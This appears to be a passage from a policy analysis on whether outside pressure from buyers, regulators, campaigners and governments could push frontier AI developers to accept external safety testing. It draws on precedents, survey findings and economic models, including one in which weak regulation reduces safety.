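Britain did not sign the September call at launch, but it will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Paris meeting that he intended to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, along with signatories of the call such as Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. It works by consensus, so any member could block an agreement, and Britain would face the same problem that has slowed the talks on autonomous weapons.

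Switzerland is due to host the next global AI summit in Geneva the same year. The leaders could set a deadline, as governments did at Seoul, by asking each developer to accept outside evaluators and publish the results before the summit. Because some companies ignored the Seoul deadline, governments could announce beforehand that they will not buy models from a developer that misses this one.

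## What the cases share, and when pressure could work on AI developers

A company gives in to outsiders when it expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. Seven practical conditions help determine whether it does, and the table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met them. For the American state laws, the home government is the US federal government.

| Condition | Ships | Clothing factories | EU AI Act | US state laws | Seoul promises | 2026 pauses | Leaders' call |
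|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the conduct | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| They control something the target needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | Partly | Partly |
| Complying is cheap beside the loss | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rivals must comply too | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| The demand is specific | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
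| A breach has an agreed consequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The home government tolerates the pressure | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Port inspections and the Bangladesh contract met nearly every condition, and both changed practices on ships and in factories. None of the five AI cases has had an agreed penalty that the home government accepts. The EU and the American states can fine developers, but the US federal government objects to both. No government opposed the Seoul promises, but companies could break them without penalty.

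Adding up the columns would be misleading because some conditions can make up for others. A small fine may be enough when complying costs almost nothing, as with California's law. But a precise demand achieves little if the people making it have no leverage over the company. Seven cases are also too few to show which conditions matter most, and anyone filling in the table already knows how the cases turned out, which may bias the entries.

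### What outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and published safety frameworks let critics compare a developer's conduct with its promises. Outsiders know far less about how a developer trains a model, how well it protects the weights, and what its staff do with the model before release. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not whether the company using it skipped a safety test. The public learned about the attacks of 2026 from a victim, the press and the developers.

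Any threat is weaker when a developer can hide its breaches. In the earlier invented example, a developer that refused tests costing $1.7 billion faced a 30% chance of exclusion from a joint market, and so an expected loss of $2.25 billion, provided the coalition was certain to notice. If the chance of discovery were only 50%, the expected loss would fall to about $1.1 billion, and the developer would skip the tests. To prevent this, the coalition would have to catch at least 76% of such breaches, or be more likely to punish the ones it caught.

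Evaluators who can read a developer's internal records would raise the chance of discovery much more than another published policy would. They could also examine models that the company never intends to sell.

### What developers stand to lose

The people most at risk from AI have little direct influence over its developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who saw each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable, but held developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions, and a chance of 10% or less with practical precautions. These estimates are opinions rather than measured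 frequencies, and the study's definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion as well as a million deaths.

In some ways, the frontier AI industry is easier to pressure than the clothing industry, because few companies train models near the frontier. These companies sell around the world, compete for a small number of specialists, and need investors to pay for training, so outsiders can press the same company through its customers, staff and investors at once.

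The main difficulty is that developers may think a lead is decisive. Suppose a developer believes that being first to build a very powerful system would be worth $1 trillion, and that two months' delay would cut its chance of being first by one percentage point. The delay then costs it $10 billion on top of any lost sales. In the joint-market example, a year's exclusion would cost it only $7.5 billion, so it would refuse to wait even if exclusion were certain. But if its rivals had to wait as long, its chance of being first would hardly change, and most of the $10 billion cost would disappear.

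A rule for all developers must also be specific enough that none of them can claim to meet it already. "Assess severe risks" would probably be too vague. A better rule might require an outside team to spend four weeks trying to make a model break into a practice network before the developer's own staff could use the model. However, specific rules go out of date, and a developer may train a model to stay just inside a numerical limit.

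### Why a regulator might not enforce the rule

An agreed penalty deters nobody if the regulator prefers not to impose it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation*, modeled three groups whose members copy whoever is doing best: users who decide whether to adopt AI, developers who decide whether to obey safety rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. Obeying pays for a developer when

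u × x × z > c

Here u is the penalty for a breach, x the share of users who adopt AI, z the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and c the cost of obeying them. If the penalty is 40, the cost is 10 and everyone adopts AI, at least a quarter of regulators must enforce the rules. A bigger penalty would reduce the required share, but it has no effect if no regulators enforce them.

In the basic model, z does tend towards zero, because enforcement costs the regulator money and its funding is the same whether or not it enforces the rules. Alalawi and colleagues find that this undermines safety however severe the penalty is. Governments could reward regulators that catch unsafe developers, but once most developers obey, there are few left to catch and the regulator again has little reason to look.

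The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only where the regulator has a good record. The Paris MoU's published lists put similar pressure on ship registries. Foreign buyers of AI could likewise ask which regulator had examined an AI system and how often that regulator had imposed penalties. But in the model, a regulator loses its funding when users stay away, whereas the EU's AI Office would not lose its budget if Europeans stopped using ChatGPT. For the same mechanism to work, the politicians who oversee the office would have to care about its record.

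### When the home government objects

A home government that opposes the pressure can retaliate against those applying it, as Washington has done with tariff threats and lawsuits. The registries that yielded to pressure over ship safety had little power to retaliate, whereas the United States and China have a great deal.

Outsiders may do better by building on something the home government has already accepted. For example, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to external auditors. Foreign regulators could require the auditors' findings before approving a product. Washington would find it harder to portray this as an attack on American industry than a new European test. The findings would be useful only if the auditors had enough access and the companies did not choose what to pass on.

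### Developers in China

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have a huge home market where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models. Losing foreign customers would therefore hurt them less than it would hurt an American company that sells everywhere except China. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing abroad, has more to lose than a company that earns most of its money at home.

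Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A European regulator could make DeepSeek withdraw its app, but DeepSeek could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, and those people could keep using the model and remove its safeguards.

Amodei estimates that the United States leads China in AI by 6 to 12 months. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so his estimate is also a rough guide to how soon anyone could download a capability that American developers had held back. Amodei is not a neutral judge, and the lag may be longer in biology than in coding. If he is roughly right, a rule that covers only American models might delay the spread of a dangerous capability by less than a year. That could still be enough time to repair vulnerable software or improve screening for dangerous biological materials.

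China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model that a company uses only internally, or offers only abroad, may therefore not need a security assessment. Internal models also mostly fall outside the EU's AI Act.

Independent campaigners in China have little room to press for more. Since 2017, most foreign non-governmental organisations have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor to set up an office on the mainland. Chinese law does not allow independent trade unions. Local activists who started a boomerang campaign by asking for help abroad would take a serious personal risk.

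Foreign pressure would therefore have to work mainly through the Chinese government, which can order a company to comply without waiting for a campaign to persuade its customers. The government has its own reasons to do so, because an escaped AI agent or a biological attack would endanger China too. Businesses abroad can add some commercial pressure by asking for test results before they build products on a Chinese model.

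### What holds campaigners back elsewhere

Most civil society organisations are not trying to influence AI. In a survey reported in *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, only 17% sought to affect how companies and governments develop, use or regulate it. About a third would like to, and nearly half did no such work.

Campaigners mainly lack money and expertise. A respondent in Nigeria told CIVICUS that the country lacked experts who could audit a company's AI system, so campaigners could not credibly challenge the system's owner. Others could not pay to attend international meetings, could not get visas, or struggled to take part in discussions held in English. These shortages limit what the leaders' call for every region to have access to testing could achieve, since a testing centre is of little use to campaigners who cannot interpret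 or publicise its results.

Secrecy is another obstacle. In the same survey, 45% of respondents complained that organisations did not disclose when and how they used AI, and 38% complained that developers did not explain how their systems worked. In countries with repressive governments, groups also feared losing their registration or facing retaliation if they criticised official uses of AI.

Funders influence what campaigners ask for. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that in India there was plenty of money for work on AI safety institutes and red lines, but none for research into whether the police or welfare offices should use AI at all. Campaigns about frontier models may therefore find funding more easily than campaigns about local harms, but they may lack the support of people more immediately concerned about police surveillance.

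These obstacles can be overcome. In Brazil, civil society groups successfully resisted a draft AI law that favoured self-regulation, although the stricter bill that followed has still not passed. About 150 groups worked together on the EU's AI Act. Most of this work concerns human rights rather than catastrophic risk, but these organisations know how to read draft laws and find allies in parliaments.

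### Whether successful campaigns are typical

Ship inspections and the Bangladesh contract are famous partly because they achieved something. People write less about campaigns that collapse quickly, so a reader who learns only about the well-known cases will expect too much from the next campaign.

Activists also choose their targets carefully. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) describes research by Tim Bartley and Curtis Child on 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000. Activists targeted about a quarter of them, though Bartley said they could credibly have accused nearly all the large clothing companies of benefiting from sweatshops. Large companies with prominent brands and good reputations were almost certain to be targeted.

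The leading AI developers seem like companies that activists would target. But activists may overlook a little-known developer with equally dangerous models, as they overlooked many clothing companies.

King (2008) studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* to examine why some boycotted companies give in. Concessions were more likely when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation had recently fallen. His later study covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). About 25% of the boycotts won a concession.

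That is a respectable success rate, but the study included only boycotts covered by at least one of five national newspapers. If these were a fifth of all boycotts, and only 5% of the rest won anything, the overall success rate would be 9%. Nobody knows the true figures, but boycotts that get no national coverage probably succeed less often.

The concessions also varied. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors* (Soule 2021) distinguishes concrete concessions from symbolic ones and from mere gestures. Publishing a safety framework and withholding a dangerous model may both count as responses to pressure, but only withholding the model costs the developer sales.

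Campaigns can hurt a company even if it refuses to change. An earlier study by Bartley and Child, summarised in *How does “naming and shaming” by Social Movements influence corporations* (2014), measured how the anti-sweatshop campaigns affected sales, share prices and reputations. It used fixed-effects regression, which compares each company with itself at other times so that lasting differences between companies do not distort the result. It also used event studies, which compare a share price after a piece of news with the price expected without that news. The campaigns reduced sales at specialised clothing and footwear brands, by 4.7% according to Soule, and the biggest events lowered share prices at least for a while.

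A 4.7% fall would cost the hypothetical developer with $60 billion in revenue about $1.4 billion in profit. That is less than the $1.7 billion it would lose if it were the only developer to accept tests, but more than the $0.5 billion it would lose if its rivals had to accept them too. A consumer campaign might therefore succeed only after a government had promised to require the tests for every developer.

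Investors may react faster than customers. The average boycotted company's share price fell by 0.5% after the announcement and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School. When Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion, a 0.7% drop would have been about $9 billion. But its value had fallen to that level from $2 trillion without a boycott, so executives might not notice the effect of a campaign. Investors might also punish a developer for agreeing to a delay.

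Street protests help mainly by attracting coverage. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found that demonstrations, celebrity support and an established organisation brought a boycott more media attention but had no direct effect on the target's share price, while continued coverage lowered it. A march of 300 people could therefore matter if it kept a story in the news for a week, though most such marches do not.

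Even that effect may be weakening. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, by 2017 King was asking whether the growing number of campaigns had reduced their influence, and suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out". AI developers face campaigns about jobs, copyright, electricity, children and catastrophic risk, so they may come to expect bad publicity every week.

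### Whether pressure moves the danger elsewhere

Pressure on some companies can send business to others that care less, as happened when tankers moved to registries that would not give in to Europe. AI customers can switch more easily than tankers, since a business may need only a few weeks to replace one model with another.

Whether this makes everyone less safe depends on how many customers move. Suppose careful developers have 80% of the market and cause one unit of harm for each unit of use, while careless developers have 20% and cause two. Total harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A testing rule that reaches only the careful developers halves the harm they cause, so the total falls to 0.8 if no customers move. If a third of the careful developers' customers leave for careless rivals, the total returns to 1.2, so the rule reduces harm as long as fewer than a third leave.

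This calculation suits ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, which increase with use. A catastrophe might take only one dangerous model and one malicious user, so the careless developers' market share matters less than whether they can build such a model. Extra customers could help them build one by paying for more training. But a careful developer that delays its model gives competitors less to copy, which may slow them down.

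Activity can also move within a company. If rules cover only models on sale, a developer has an incentive to keep its most capable model for internal use. That would reduce the public's risk from malicious customers but increase the risk from the developer's own AI agents. Rules that apply before internal use begins would remove this incentive.

If outsiders cannot extend a rule to the less careful companies, they can still ask cloud providers to check who is running a dangerous open-weight model, or help hospitals and power companies defend themselves. These measures work whether the model was developed in the United States or China.

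### How a weak rule can reduce safety

One objection is that a minimum standard can make products less safe than having no standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how this can happen when one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as a hospital chatbot.

In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer brings it to a level β₀, and the adapter can then raise it to β₁. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If revenue equals β₁ and they split it equally, their profits are

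developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

adapter: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are costs, which grow faster as a company adds more safety. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the government requires adapters to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.49, a standard the product already meets. The developer then stops spending on safety, knowing that the adapter will still bring the product up to 0.49 because it makes a tiny profit by doing so and none by giving up. The adapter ends up paying for all the safety work, and the public gets a slightly less safe product.

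| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The drop can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.4 would reduce it by a fifth. If the minimum were below 0.375, the developer would carry on as before, because a product that only just complied would lose more in revenue than it saved in costs. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule on adapters backfires.

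In the last row, regulating both companies avoids the problem, and both earn more than they would without rules. They could have agreed to this themselves, but each would have been tempted to spend less than it promised. The law makes their promises believable. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules that fell mainly on the adapter again reduced safety, while rules that fell about equally on both companies could benefit everyone.

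The result does not apply to every weak rule. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on the developers, so developers cannot leave the required safety work to other companies. The EU's rules for high-risk uses are closer to the modeled rule because they fall largely on companies that build products such as recruitment software. If those rules applied without the duties for general-purpose models, developers might leave more of the safety work to their customers.

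The model also assumes that an adapter can do whatever safety work the developer leaves out. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, since the company adapting it for a hospital can add checks. It is much less plausible for preventing theft of the AI's weights or an escape during training, which happen before the adapter receives anything. The model has only one general-purpose developer and no competing countries, and it assumes that every company that sells a product obeys the rules. It is therefore a warning about where to place a rule, but weak evidence about what a treaty between governments would do.

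A European government that cannot regulate a developer in China may decide to regulate only the European companies that adapt its open-weight AI model. In the simple model, such a rule backfires when it leads the developer to spend less on safety. That cannot happen if the developer earns nothing from the AI's use, because it would spend nothing on safety even without the rule. A developer that receives a share of the adapters' revenue could still cut back.

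Weak rules may also affect politics. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* argues that they could make stronger rules seem normal, or could let legislators say they have already dealt with the problem, and finds the evidence unclear. It adds that campaigners lose little by supporting a weak bill when no stronger bill is competing with it. They would lose more by supporting a weak federal law that blocked stricter state laws. Supporters of such a law could truthfully say it created a national standard, even though Californians might end up with less protection than before.
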